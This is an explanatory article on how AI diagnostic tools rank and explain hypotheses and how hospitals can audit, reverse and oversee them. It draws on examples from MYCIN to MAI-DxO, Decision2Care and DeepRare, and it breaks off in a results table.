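# AI-assisted ranking and explanation of diagnostic hypotheses: accountability, auditability and reversibility under human governance

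## Ranked diagnoses, their explanations and the four conditions for governing them

Diagnosis is the search for the cause of a problem. A doctor looks for the disease behind a patient's chest pain, and an engineer looks for the fault that stopped a website from taking payments. The possible causes they consider are called diagnostic hypotheses. AI systems now do part of this work in hospitals and technical operations. Many are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in text. Some are agents, which choose and carry out steps, such as ordering a test or querying a log, before they answer. These systems usually produce a ranked list of hypotheses with a reason for each.

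A person still has to decide what to do with the ranked list of diagnoses, and someone has to answer for the result. A hospital or company therefore needs to know how often the list contains the right diagnosis, and also whether its staff can check the reasons given, reconstruct how a decision was made, reverse a mistake and overrule the tool.

### Why doctors and engineers rank their hypotheses

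A differential diagnosis is a doctor's list of the diseases that could explain a patient's findings, usually in order of likelihood or urgency. Engineers use root cause analysis to find the fault that set off a failure in a technical system. Both fields rank possible causes because most symptoms have several and nobody can check them all at once. Tests take time and money, and some carry risks. People use the ranking to decide what to check first.

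Ranking diagnoses by likelihood can give a different order from ranking them by urgency. A strained muscle may be the most likely cause of chest pain, but a clot in the lung can kill, so a doctor may want to rule out the clot first. An engineer who suspects a faulty software release may still check for data corruption first, because corruption can spread while the system runs.

A list also keeps lower-ranked hypotheses in view, which gives some protection against anchoring, the habit of holding on to an early hypothesis after contrary evidence arrives. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes diagnosis as repeated rounds of gathering evidence and testing hypotheses. On that view, a ranking belongs to one moment on the decision path, the sequence of tests, treatments and judgements between first contact and final diagnosis.

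### An invented patient with chest pain

The patient and all the numbers in this example are invented. A doctor considers three explanations for the patient's sudden chest pain: pulmonary embolism (a clot that blocks an artery in the lung), pneumonia and a strained muscle. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* names pulmonary embolism among the conditions that doctors are especially likely to miss or diagnose late. The doctor assumes that exactly one of the three explanations is true and, based on earlier patients with the same complaint, starts with probabilities of 0.10 for pulmonary embolism, 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.60 for a strained muscle.

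Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising such probabilities after a new finding. The doctor multiplies the probability of each disease by how often the new finding occurs in patients with that disease, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

A blood test comes back positive, as it does in 95% of patients with embolism, 60% of those with pneumonia and 40% of those with a strain. Multiplying these rates by the prior probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 gives 0.095, 0.180 and 0.240. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.515, gives updated probabilities of 0.18, 0.35 and 0.47. The probability of embolism has nearly doubled but is still the lowest of the three. Then a scan comes back positive, which happens in 90% of patients with embolism and only 3% of those with either of the other conditions. The same calculation raises the probability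 of embolism to 0.87.

| Hypothesis | Start | Blood test positive in | After blood test | Scan positive in | After scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.10 | 95% | 0.18 | 90% | 0.87 |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 60% | 0.35 | 3% | 0.06 |
| Muscle strain | 0.60 | 40% | 0.47 | 3% | 0.07 |

The accuracy of the calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is conditional independence. O'Connor and Sox (1991) explain in *Bayesian Reasoning in Medicine* that Bayes' theorem relies on it in its usual medical form. It means that among patients with the same disease, a positive blood test makes a positive scan neither more nor less likely. Without this assumption, the doctor would need a frequency for every combination of findings, which for twenty yes-or-no findings means 1,048,575 numbers per disease instead of twenty. The second assumption is that frequencies from a group apply to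 an individual patient. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* treats the gap between population and individual as one that no technical advance can fully close.

Suppose the radiology department discovers an hour later that the scan belongs to another patient. If the record holds each result, the frequencies the doctor used and the ranking before and after, the doctor can remove the scan and return to 0.18, 0.35 and 0.47. The last ranking alone is not enough to recover those figures, because countless combinations of starting points and test results lead to 0.87, 0.06 and 0.07. If the record also holds the scan's frequencies, the doctor can recover the earlier figures only approximately, because working backwards from the rounded ranking gives 0.18, 0.38 and 0.44.

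Taking the scan's numbers out of the ranking doesn't undo what people did because of the scan, so the record must show those actions too. During that hour the doctor may have started a blood thinner, cancelled a chest X-ray that would have shown pneumonia, and noted a sore calf as one more sign of a clot. The other patient now has a missing result, and somebody should review that patient's ranking. The repair is even harder if a language model wrote the ranking as prose, since there may be no separate number for the scan to take out. Someone then has to run the tool again without the scan, and the new answer may differ from the old one for unrelated reasons.

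### Why a good list can carry bad probabilities

Researchers often score ranked lists by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct answer is among the first k entries. If the invented patient has an embolism, the ranking after the blood test fails at top-1 but succeeds at top-3. The top-3 success is uninformative because the list had only three candidates.

Calibration is how closely a tool's stated probabilities match how often its hypotheses prove correct. If a tool is well calibrated, about 70% of the hypotheses it assigns a probability of 0.70 are correct.

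A tool can rank diagnoses accurately but give them poorly calibrated probabilities, or the reverse. Suppose a tool places the correct disease among its first three entries for 90 of 100 patients, a top-3 accuracy of 90%. If it always gives its first entry a probability of 0.95, but that entry is right for only 50 patients, a doctor who believed the 0.95 would stop testing too early in half the cases. Conversely, in a clinic where twenty diseases are equally common, a tool that gives each disease a probability of 0.05 for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but it has a top-3 accuracy of 15% and is useless for diagnosis.

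High top-k accuracy gives the person who oversees the tool a reason to read the shortlist. The decision to order another test or treat now depends on how much weight the first entry deserves, which is a matter of calibration. If the tool ranks diagnoses without giving probabilities, the reader has to judge that weight without its help.

### What counts as an explanation

One form of explanation gives a probability and the findings that changed it. For example, it might state that the scan raised the probability of embolism from 0.18 to 0.87. A reader can then recalculate the probability, dispute the accuracy assumed for the scan, or ask whose scan it was.

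A citation points to a medical paper, a guideline or a line in a server log. The reader can open the source to check whether it exists, supports the claim and applies to the case. Even a citation that passes these checks played no part in the ranking if the tool fetched it after the ranking was complete.

Most people find a written rationale the easiest kind of explanation to read, but it is the hardest to check as an account of how the tool reached its answer. A faithful explanation states what produced the output, rather than a plausible story told afterwards. Suppose a language model attributes an outage to a new release and writes that the errors began two minutes after the release went live. The timing may be correct, but the model may have ranked the release first because releases were so often blamed in the incident reports it learned from. An engineer can verify the timing in the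 log, but can't tell from the log whether the timing is why the model ranked the release first. It is therefore much easier to require that the facts in a rationale be checkable than that the rationale be faithful, and a buyer should know which of these the vendor has shown.

### Grounded, auditable, reversible, and under accountable oversight

A hypothesis is grounded when a reader can trace the claims supporting it to the case's own data or to a source that confirms them. In the clinic, "embolism, because of the positive scan" is grounded if the scan exists, is positive and belongs to this patient. The invented example failed on the last point, although it looked well supported. In engineering, "the database ran out of connections" is grounded if the engineer can look up the connection count for that database at that minute. A grounded hypothesis can still be false, since a patient with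 excellent evidence of pneumonia may turn out to have something else.

A diagnosis is auditable when a later reviewer can see from the records what was known, considered and decided at each step. For the chest-pain patient, the records must show the time of each result, the ranking before and after it, and who ordered the blood thinner. For an outage, they must show the queries an agent ran, the data that came back, the causes it dropped and the commands that followed. A final report written from memory the next day is not enough, even if its author is honest.

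Reversible means correctable, at three levels.

- The hypothesis: people can revise it. The doctor removes the stray scan and restores the earlier ranking; the engineer drops "overloaded database" on learning that the graph came from a different server.
- The action: people can undo what they did on the strength of the hypothesis. The doctor can stop a blood thinner but cannot reverse a bleed it has already caused. The engineer often has a rollback, the return of a technical system to an earlier working state, though no rollback brings back data that nobody had copied.
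- The tool: its owner can withdraw it or return it to an earlier version. A hospital whose updated tool starts to rank embolism too low goes back to last month's version; an operations team switches off its diagnostic agent and reads the logs by hand, provided that someone on the team still can.

A hospital can easily have reversibility at one level and lack it at another. It may be able to change a diagnosis in seconds but have no way to find the patients affected by a faulty version of the system.

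Accountable oversight is review by a named person who has the information, time and authority to change the result and who answers for it. Examples are a physician who sees the scan and the patient's identity, has ten minutes for the case and can reject the ranking, and an on-call engineer who can halt an agent's proposed restart and is named as responsible for the incident. A physician who must approve sixty rankings an hour has the authority but not the time, and a technician who sees the conclusion without the log lacks the information. Even a reviewer with enough information, time and authority is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when the evidence or one's own judgement contradicts it. Randomized trials have measured this bias in doctors.

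These four definitions are the standard for assessing the nine cases that follow. A tool can satisfy all four and still rank diagnoses badly, because none of them requires accuracy. They ensure that people can find out when a tool ranks badly and act on it.

### From Bayes' theorem to the "Greek oracle"

Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, set out to describe how physicians reason in terms of logic, probability and the value of outcomes, and proposed using Bayes' theorem to weigh diseases against findings. But researchers mostly lacked the records needed to estimate the starting probabilities and frequencies that the theorem requires, as Adams notes in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. In the 1970s and 1980s, many builders of diagnostic programs turned instead to expert systems, which apply knowledge written down by specialists. One of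 these was MYCIN, which a Stanford group began in the early 1970s to give advice on infections and antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes its knowledge as rules of the form "if A and B, then C", which the program worked through backwards from the conclusion it was trying to establish. Each rule had a number for the strength of its conclusion, as a substitute for the missing probabilities.

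MYCIN is still a useful model of faithful explanation. When the program asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the rule it was working on, the conditions already established and the conclusion that depended on the answer. Typing HOW showed the basis for any established fact, which might be another rule or the physician's own earlier answer. Scott, Clancey and colleagues explain in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that MYCIN could do this because it recorded every goal and every rule it tried during a consultation, including whether the rule succeeded and, if it failed, why. This record supplied both the explanations and the audit trail. A printed rule showed what produced the advice but gave no evidence that the rule was medically sound.

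The University of Pittsburgh group behind INTERNIST-1, a program meant to cover all of internal medicine, worked on that second problem. Miller, one of the program's developers, recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010) that a finding could enter a disease's profile only if two separate groups had reported it from patients they had observed themselves. An average profile held 85 findings, each scored from 0 to 5 for how strongly it suggested the disease and from 1 to 5 for how often it occurred in patients with the disease. When the program missed a confirmed diagnosis, the physician Jack Myers did what the group called an "autopsy on the system", and changed the knowledge base only if the published literature filled the gap. The group stored its test cases and reran the textbook ones every two to three years to check that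 later changes had not broken diagnoses the program used to get right. In present terms, this was grounding by rule and auditing at the level of the tool. The group did it all by hand, which Miller estimates took about 50 person-years.

INTERNIST-1 was not a practical aid. *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) tested the program on 19 published hospital case exercises. By Miller's later account, the results were impressive but revealed serious gaps. The program could not represent how severe a disease was or the order in which symptoms had appeared, so it could barely distinguish appendicitis that had developed within hours from a long-standing bowel disease. A single consultation took 60 to 90 minutes.

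Miller and Masarie, two members of the Pittsburgh project, criticised its basic design in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990). They argued that early developers, themselves included, had chosen an over-ambitious model of diagnostic support, and that this had contributed to doctors' reluctance to adopt it. In the oracle model, the physician supplies answers and waits passively for the verdict. Shortliffe, who had helped to build MYCIN, endorsed the criticism a year later in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, saying that the model wasted the physician's skill as an observer and gave the user too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge.

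Quick Medical Reference (QMR), the successor to INTERNIST-1, used the same knowledge base but gave the physician a more active role. A physician could enter four findings and get a ranked list of 135 possibilities within seconds. The physician could also propose a diagnosis and have the program show which findings it explained, which expected findings were absent, and which had not yet been checked. The programs' performance was another reason to keep the physician active. *Health, Digital Health and Decision Support* (Lovis, 2022) describes a 1992 test in which ten clinical experts compared QMR with three rival systems. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, and none of the four systems proposed even half of the diagnoses the experts had suggested.

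## Agents that rank diagnoses while ordering tests: MAI-DxO and Decision2Care

QMR and its rivals ranked diseases from findings that a physician had already collected. Newer agents also choose which findings to collect. They ask about the patient's history, order tests and revise the ranking after each result. An auditor therefore has to check these steps as well as the final list, because a wrong diagnosis may result from the agent's failure to order a test.

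Two of these agents leave very different records. Microsoft's MAI-DxO works through a written debate, while Decision2Care, from the University of Pennsylvania and RWTH Aachen University, returns only probabilities for a list of options.

### One model in the roles of five doctors

MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) is a program that organises the steps a language model takes. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) describes how a single model plays a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked differential of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after every new finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" proposes up to three tests that would best separate the leading hypotheses. "Dr. Challenger" looks for signs of anchoring, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. "Dr. Stewardship"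 argues for cheaper tests, and "Dr. Checklist" checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent. After the debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or, if its certainty is above a threshold, commits to a diagnosis.

One of their cases was a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered expensive tests including a brain scan, and reached a wrong diagnosis. The total cost was $3,431. In MAI-DxO, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of poisoning inside the hospital in the first round, and the panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The answer was yes, and a blood test supported poisoning, for a total cost of $795.

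After reading several such cases, Nori and colleagues credit the changes of course to Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger. This interpretation is reasonable, but transcripts can't establish it. A firmer test would rerun the same cases without Dr. Challenger. Readers also can't recompute the probabilities to check them unless the model states how common each finding is in each disease.

### Findings released only on request

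Nori and colleagues tested MAI-DxO on 304 teaching cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to request everything else, whereas most earlier tests gave the model the whole case at once. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file, including the final diagnosis. It releases a finding only in response to a specific question or test order, and it does not interpret results.

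Doctors and models often asked for tests that the published case didn't mention. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but this revealed which lines of inquiry the original doctors had not pursued. The researchers therefore had it invent a result consistent with the rest of the case, without labeling it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. The invented results make the exercise more realistic, but they also mean that some of the evidence behind a benchmark diagnosis did not come from a real patient.

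A third model, the Judge, scores how closely the final answer matches the published diagnosis, from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, on the reasoning that treatment would then be largely the same. Physicians also graded 112 of the answers. They disagreed with the Judge on five, and thought it too strict in four of those.

### MAI-DxO against generalist physicians

For comparison, 21 physicians from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years of experience, worked through cases in the same text interface. Seventeen were in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, whereas the figures for the AI systems below cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap between the physicians and the AI systems.

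| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 without the panel | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the lead over the physicians comes from o3 itself. Adding one panel without a spending limit raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but it cut the cost of the work-up by 40%. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel. The costs are estimated from one US health system's price list, plus $300 per visit.

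In the company post *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) advertised a success rate for MAI-DxO more than four times that of experienced physicians. But Nori and colleagues had barred the physicians from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources, because the original cases are on the internet. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that physicians normally consult textbooks and colleagues, and that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions.

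The peer-reviewed version, which *Science* published in October 2026, answers part of this objection. According to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the physicians could now use textbooks and the internet. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) puts MAI-DxO at 83.2% on the journal cases and the physicians at 36.1%. On 325 emergency department encounters, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%, a ratio of 1.7. On the journal cases, MAI-DxO's figure fell from about four times the physicians' to a little over twice theirs, which suggests that the ban on references accounted for a good part of the original gap.

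Nobody in either version examined a patient. The hand-sanitizer case depended on a truthful answer to a direct question, but a real patient might have lied or been too confused to reply. None of the journal cases involved a healthy person or a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a disease that isn't there. An agent that suspected a rare disease in every patient would do far better on these cases than in a family practice. The score includes the price of a test but not its risk or discomfort, so it would not capture harm done on the way to a correct diagnosis, the subject of the ClinTraj study. Microsoft's researchers plan to test MAI-DxO next on triage in the emergency waiting rooms of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

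### OpenAI's o1 on the records of 76 emergency patients

Peter Brodeur and colleagues at the same Boston hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI language model, on published journal cases and on the records of 76 real patients from their own emergency department. They reported the results in *Science* in April 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, the model worked from triage notes, the brief record made on arrival, and gave the exact or a very close diagnosis for 67% of the emergency patients. Two attending physicians did so for 55% and 50%, which put the model ahead of the better physician by about nine patients. For the wider set of cases, M3 Global Research, a market research company, puts the figure at roughly 80%.

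KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a patient who came in with a pulmonary embolism, improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing, but the model correctly pointed to the patient's history of lupus, which can inflame the heart.

These were ordinary, incomplete hospital records, which makes the result more persuasive than another score on teaching cases. But o1 ordered no tests for these patients. It worked from what hospital staff had already asked, measured and written down, so the study supports its ranking of diagnoses but does not show how well it chooses tests. It also received only text and could not see images or the patient. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told KIOS that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

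### How Decision2Care reaches a diagnosis without writing

Hospitals review missed diagnoses at morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors ask what their colleagues knew at each step and why they did or didn't order a test. Bao, Wu and colleagues built Decision2Care (*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, 2026) so that doctors could review an agent's work-up in the same way. They argue that when an agent writes text, the transcript shows what it did, but its explanation may omit the findings that led to the decision.

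Decision2Care combines a decision model, which assigns probabilities to possible answers, with a controller, a program that uses fixed rules to turn those probabilities into actions. The model handles two types of question. A "Choice" is a list of named options, and the model returns a probability for each, summing to 1. A "Noul" is a yes-or-no question, such as whether to order a particular blood test now, and the model returns the probability of yes. The controller carries out the most probable action in a Choice and treats a Noul as yes if that probability is at least 0.5.

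A work-up begins with the patient's recorded history. The model answers a Choice among the available actions: examine the patient, check vital signs, order laboratory tests, order imaging, review home medication or give the final diagnosis. If examining the patient is the most probable action, the model answers a Noul for each body system, and the controller adds the recorded findings for every system that reaches 0.5. The next round starts from this longer record. Once the final diagnosis is the most probable action, the model answers a series of Choices to move from the broad chapters of ICD-10-CM, the US system of diagnosis codes, to a single code. An average case takes 233 questions.

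The log contains every question, the patient information available at the time, the probabilities returned and the rule applied. A reviewer can therefore go back to any point and repeat the question, either unchanged or with a result removed. The menus also prevent the agent from ordering a test that doesn't exist, a familiar failure of language models.

### Accuracy, speed and the mix of patients

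Bao and colleagues ran Decision2Care on 546 past emergency admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess, each with one of 12 diseases. They compared it with MIRA-v2, an agent that writes text, questions a simulated patient and orders tests in a virtual health record. They ran MIRA-v2 with three language models.

| Agent | Correct diagnoses | Median time per case | Cost of one run on all 546 |
|---|---|---|---|
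| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 2.2 s | $1.31 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 92.7 s | $20.50 |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92.4 s | $69.10 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100.1 s | $79.70 |

Decision2Care is at the lower end of this range, and its deficit against GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant. More than half of that deficit came from cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, which the agent often coded as gallstones without inflammation. Replacing the standard decision model, a commercial model called Jev, raised accuracy in cholecystitis from 77.7% to 80.6% with one alternative and to 87.8% with another. The weakness therefore seems to come from Jev rather than the method.

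The overall figure also depends heavily on the mix of patients. Appendicitis and cholecystitis make up just over half of the admissions, and Decision2Care identified appendicitis almost every time. It was right in only 45.7% of pneumonia cases, and no version of MIRA-v2 did better than 53.3%. However, only 21 patients had pneumonia.

Because each case takes 2.2 seconds, a reviewer can rerun the work-up with a different set of test results while the patient's doctor waits.

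### The patient whose gallbladder was already gone

One patient in the study had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after gallbladder removal. From the history alone, the agent gave cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, a probability of 0.89, although the patient no longer had a gallbladder. The agent probably made this mistake because the history named cholecystitis as the reason for the operation. It gave pulmonary embolism, the correct diagnosis, a probability of 0.05, which rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a CT scan of the chest.

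Bao and colleagues chose this case partly because the ranking changed so much, so it isn't typical. Across all admissions and repeated runs, the correct disease ranked first in 71.4% of runs based on the history alone and in 93.3% at the end. Test results moved the correct disease into first place in about 124 cases per run and displaced it from first place in four.

The rise from 0.45 to 0.96 multiplies the odds of embolism by about 29, close to the factor of 30 used with Bayes' theorem for the invented scan in the chest-pain example. A colleague could dispute the frequencies behind the 30. Decision2Care's log records the probability before the scan, the scan report and the probability after it, but not the basis for the factor of 29.

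### Removing a result and asking again

Bao and colleagues tested which results a diagnosis depended on by deleting one source of information from each patient's completed chart and having the model diagnose the patient again. Lipase and amylase are the blood tests that guidelines use to identify pancreatitis, an inflamed pancreas. Deleting them lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points among the 37 pancreatitis patients who had the results, a net loss of 20 correct diagnoses. Deleting any other source did not change accuracy for pancreatitis. Across all diseases, deleting CT reports lowered accuracy by 24.4 points among the patients who had them, while deleting routine blood tests, the examination or the vital signs changed it by 1.3 points or less.

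This is much better evidence than a written rationale that mentions lipase, because it shows that the diagnosis changes when the result is removed, and that it changes where doctors would expect. It can also reveal effects that nobody would write into a rationale. Among all 152 patients with lipase and amylase results, the net loss was only about 15 correct diagnoses. Since 20 were lost among patients with pancreatitis, removing the tests must have corrected about five diagnoses in patients with other diseases.

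The deletion test leaves the rest of the work-up unchanged, but an agent that had never seen the lipase result might have ordered a scan instead and reached the same diagnosis. Bao and colleagues reran whole work-ups with the decisive results replaced by normal ones, and accuracy fell to 22.2%.

### Four confident mistakes

After each diagnosis, the model also estimates the probability that the diagnosis is correct. Bao and colleagues simulated a rule under which the agent keeps cases with a probability of 0.70 or above and sends the rest to a doctor. The agent kept 269 of the 546 cases and was right in 265 of them. Of the 277 cases that would have gone to doctors, the agent's diagnosis was wrong in 67, or about one in four. MIRA-v2 separates its correct and incorrect diagnoses about as well, but it has to work up each patient five times and measure how closely the answers agree.

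The researchers traced each of the four confident mistakes to a single imaging report, after which the agent's confidence rose from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85. In one patient with pancreatitis, the ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent coded acute cholecystitis without ever ordering pancreatic enzyme tests. When the researchers added the patient's lipase result to the chart, the diagnosis stayed wrong but the confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a doctor. In the other three patients, removing the imaging report was enough to correct the diagnosis.

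One of those three is arguably not a mistake. The scan, taken the day after a gallbladder operation, described bleeding in the abdomen, and the agent coded the bleeding. The hospital's official diagnosis was cholecystitis, the reason for the operation. An accuracy score alone would not show this, but a reviewer with the log could see it in a minute or two.

The reliability of the 0.70 threshold depends on the data behind it. Bao and colleagues evaluated how well the confidence ranks cases but did not establish its calibration, so a hospital would have to check both the calibration and the threshold on its own patients.

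### What a reviewer can and cannot learn from the log

Decision2Care meets most of the definition of auditable because its log records each decision as the agent makes it. The controller's rules are faithful explanations in the strict sense. When the agent orders a test, it does so because the probability is 0.5 or higher.

Decision2Care offers no explanation beyond that probability. Unlike MYCIN, it can't display a rule connecting the finding to the conclusion, because the connection is made inside a neural network. A reviewer can establish that the ultrasound report changed the diagnosis, but not why the model gave the radiologist's phrase more weight than the rest of the chart. Citations to medical sources, like those DeepRare provides for its reasoning, wouldn't explain this, because they don't show how one patient's result affected the decision.

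The controller never acts on the differential. Bao and colleagues produced it after the run by running a separate query on the saved records, with the 12 diseases and "other" as the options. The final diagnosis comes instead from the full tree of codes. The correct disease ranked first in the differential in 93.3% of runs, but the final code was correct in only 86.5%. In at least one run in fifteen, then, a reviewer would see the correct disease ranked first in the differential but a wrong final diagnosis.

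Identical requests to Jev can return different probabilities. Overall accuracy varied little, from 85.9% to 87.0% over five runs, but a single decision near 0.5 could go either way. A reviewer who removes a result and sees the decision change should therefore also repeat the original request a few times. The repeats must use the same version of the model. A hospital that hosts its own model can keep the old version, and Bao and colleagues showed that local hosting is feasible by running the two alternative models on a small local machine.

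A clear record doesn't guarantee that people will spot errors in it. In a separate part of the study, the agent predicted whether patients would die, and three intensive-care clinicians each reviewed 72 of these cases. They could see the agent's steps but not the outcomes. The researchers had deliberately included many wrong predictions, 33 of the 72. The clinicians rated the prediction as at least defensible in 182 of 216 reviews, which means they accepted a wrong prediction in at least 65 of the 99 reviews where there was one. A wrong prediction can still be defensible, because whether a patient survives is partly a matter of chance. In 20 of the 33 cases, at least two of the three clinicians had also predicted the outcome wrongly.

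### Old records and a short list of diseases

Decision2Care's patients had already left the hospital when the agent saw their records. If it requested a scan that the original doctors had not ordered, it received a message that no report was available. This happened with 28% of its CT requests and 85% of its MRI requests. Nori and colleagues had abandoned this kind of reply because it gives hints. The existence of a chest CT report suggests that a doctor already suspected a problem in the chest, and the agent benefits from that suspicion.

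Every patient also had one of the 12 diseases, so although the agent could have chosen any ICD-10-CM code, the study can't show how it behaves when a patient has a different disease or none. This matters especially for the confidence score, because unfamiliar cases most need to reach a doctor. Bao and colleagues call for prospective trials to find out how clinicians use the record, what the review costs and whether patients benefit.

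### Freezing the AI's answer before the doctor edits it

Decision2Care's log ends with the agent's diagnosis, so it omits any later correction by the doctor. Many systems destroy the evidence of such corrections by overwriting the AI's answer with the edited version. *Modeling Expert–AI Diagnostic Alignment via Immutable Inference Snapshots* (Panagoulias, Tsichrintzi and colleagues, 2026) tries a simple remedy in dermatology. A language model that can process images writes a report from a photograph of the skin, giving a main diagnosis and alternatives. The system stores this report as a snapshot that no one can change. A physician then confirms, removes, adds or refines entries, and the system saves the result as a second report.

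The researchers compare the two reports at four levels, from strictest to loosest. At the first, the main diagnoses match exactly. At the second, they are similar in wording, as "psoriasis" and "plaque psoriasis" are. At the third, one report's main diagnosis appears among the other's alternatives, which means that the physician changed the order. At the fourth, at least one diagnosis in one report matches one in the other.

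The main diagnosis matched exactly in 15 of 21 cases (71.4%), and allowing for similar wording added no matches. The physician had reordered the list in five cases (23.8%). At the loosest level, agreement was 100%. The paper's numbers are inconsistent, with 19 complete pairs of reports in one place and 21 in another, and a reordering rate of 36.8% as well as 23.8%.

The 100% figure is not very informative, because two short lists of plausible skin diseases for the same photograph will nearly always share an entry. The 71.4% is more useful but still ambiguous, because each physician started from the AI's report and edited it. A physician who agreed with the diagnosis and one who accepted it without much thought would leave the same pair of reports. One of the study's two physicians kept the main diagnosis in 13 of 16 cases and the other in two of five, but because only one physician reviewed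 each case, it is impossible to tell whether the second had harder cases or stricter standards. Asking physicians to record their own diagnosis before they open the AI's report would distinguish those who agreed with the AI from those who merely accepted its diagnosis, but it would require storing a third report and take about a minute of the physician's time.

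## Linking each hypothesis to evidence: DeepRare and checkable explanations

Decision2Care records a probability at every step but gives the doctor no medical reason to believe it. DeepRare, a system for diagnosing rare diseases from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Xinhua Hospital, attaches a written argument to every disease on its list, with references to papers, databases and earlier cases. A doctor can look up most of these references, but it is harder to find out whether they affected the ranking. Two other methods, abductive explanations and VERDICT, replace the written argument with one that a computer can verify.

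### Thousands of diseases and few specialists

*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. There are more than 7,000 such diseases, about 80% of them genetic, and researchers identify another 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases each year. Patients often wait more than five years for a diagnosis. Few doctors have seen more than a handful of these diseases, so a list of five candidates can help them decide which test to order or which specialist to ask, even when the first candidate is wrong.

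Genetic testing adds a second long list. Exome sequencing reads the parts of the genome that code for proteins, and *Integration of Machine Learning-Based Pathogenicity Prediction and Phenotype Matching Improves Variant Prioritization* notes that each exome or genome test returns thousands of variants for a clinical scientist to review by hand. Exomiser, a program launched in 2014, ranks the variants by how rare they are, how damaging they are likely to be and how well the affected gene fits the patient's symptoms. In a test on 134 patients with retinal diseases, *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* found that Exomiser put the correct variant first in 74% of cases, but in only 3% when it had no symptom data. According to *The Monarch Initiative in 2019*, Exomiser's users included the UK's 100,000 Genomes Project.

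### How DeepRare drafts, checks and re-ranks

A doctor can give DeepRare a free-text description, a list of coded symptoms, a file of genetic variants or any combination of these. The codes come from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 abnormalities. If the doctor enters free text, a language model picks out the symptoms, and a matching program converts each one to the closest standard term and discards any that have no close match.

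DeepRare then searches the web and medical sources such as PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and Orphanet and OMIM, two catalogues of rare and genetic diseases. By default, it takes up to five pages from each source. A small language model summarizes the pages and drops those that aren't medical. DeepRare also compares the patient's codes with 67,795 earlier cases, selects the 50 most similar and reranks them with a model trained on medical searches. Two older diagnostic programs and a language model working without sources add suggestions.

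The central language model, DeepSeek-V3 in the standard version, uses this material to draft a list of five diseases. If there is a variant file, Exomiser ranks the variants and the central model revises the draft. DeepRare then looks up each disease on the list, and the model judges whether it is correct for this patient. If the model rejects them all, the process starts again with a deeper search. Otherwise, the model writes the final ranking, with a few sentences of reasoning and numbered references for each disease. Finally, a program deletes links that don't work.

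### How often the right disease comes first

Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare on 6,563 cases in nine datasets, which came from published papers, case reports and hospitals in Germany, the US and China. Another language model, GPT-4o, decided whether an entry on the list matched the confirmed diagnosis. The table shows top-1 accuracy on the seven public datasets, where DeepRare received only coded symptoms. The last column gives results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode, which ranked second among the methods they compared.

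| Dataset | Cases | DeepRare | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME (published cases) | 40 | 70.0% | 27.5% |
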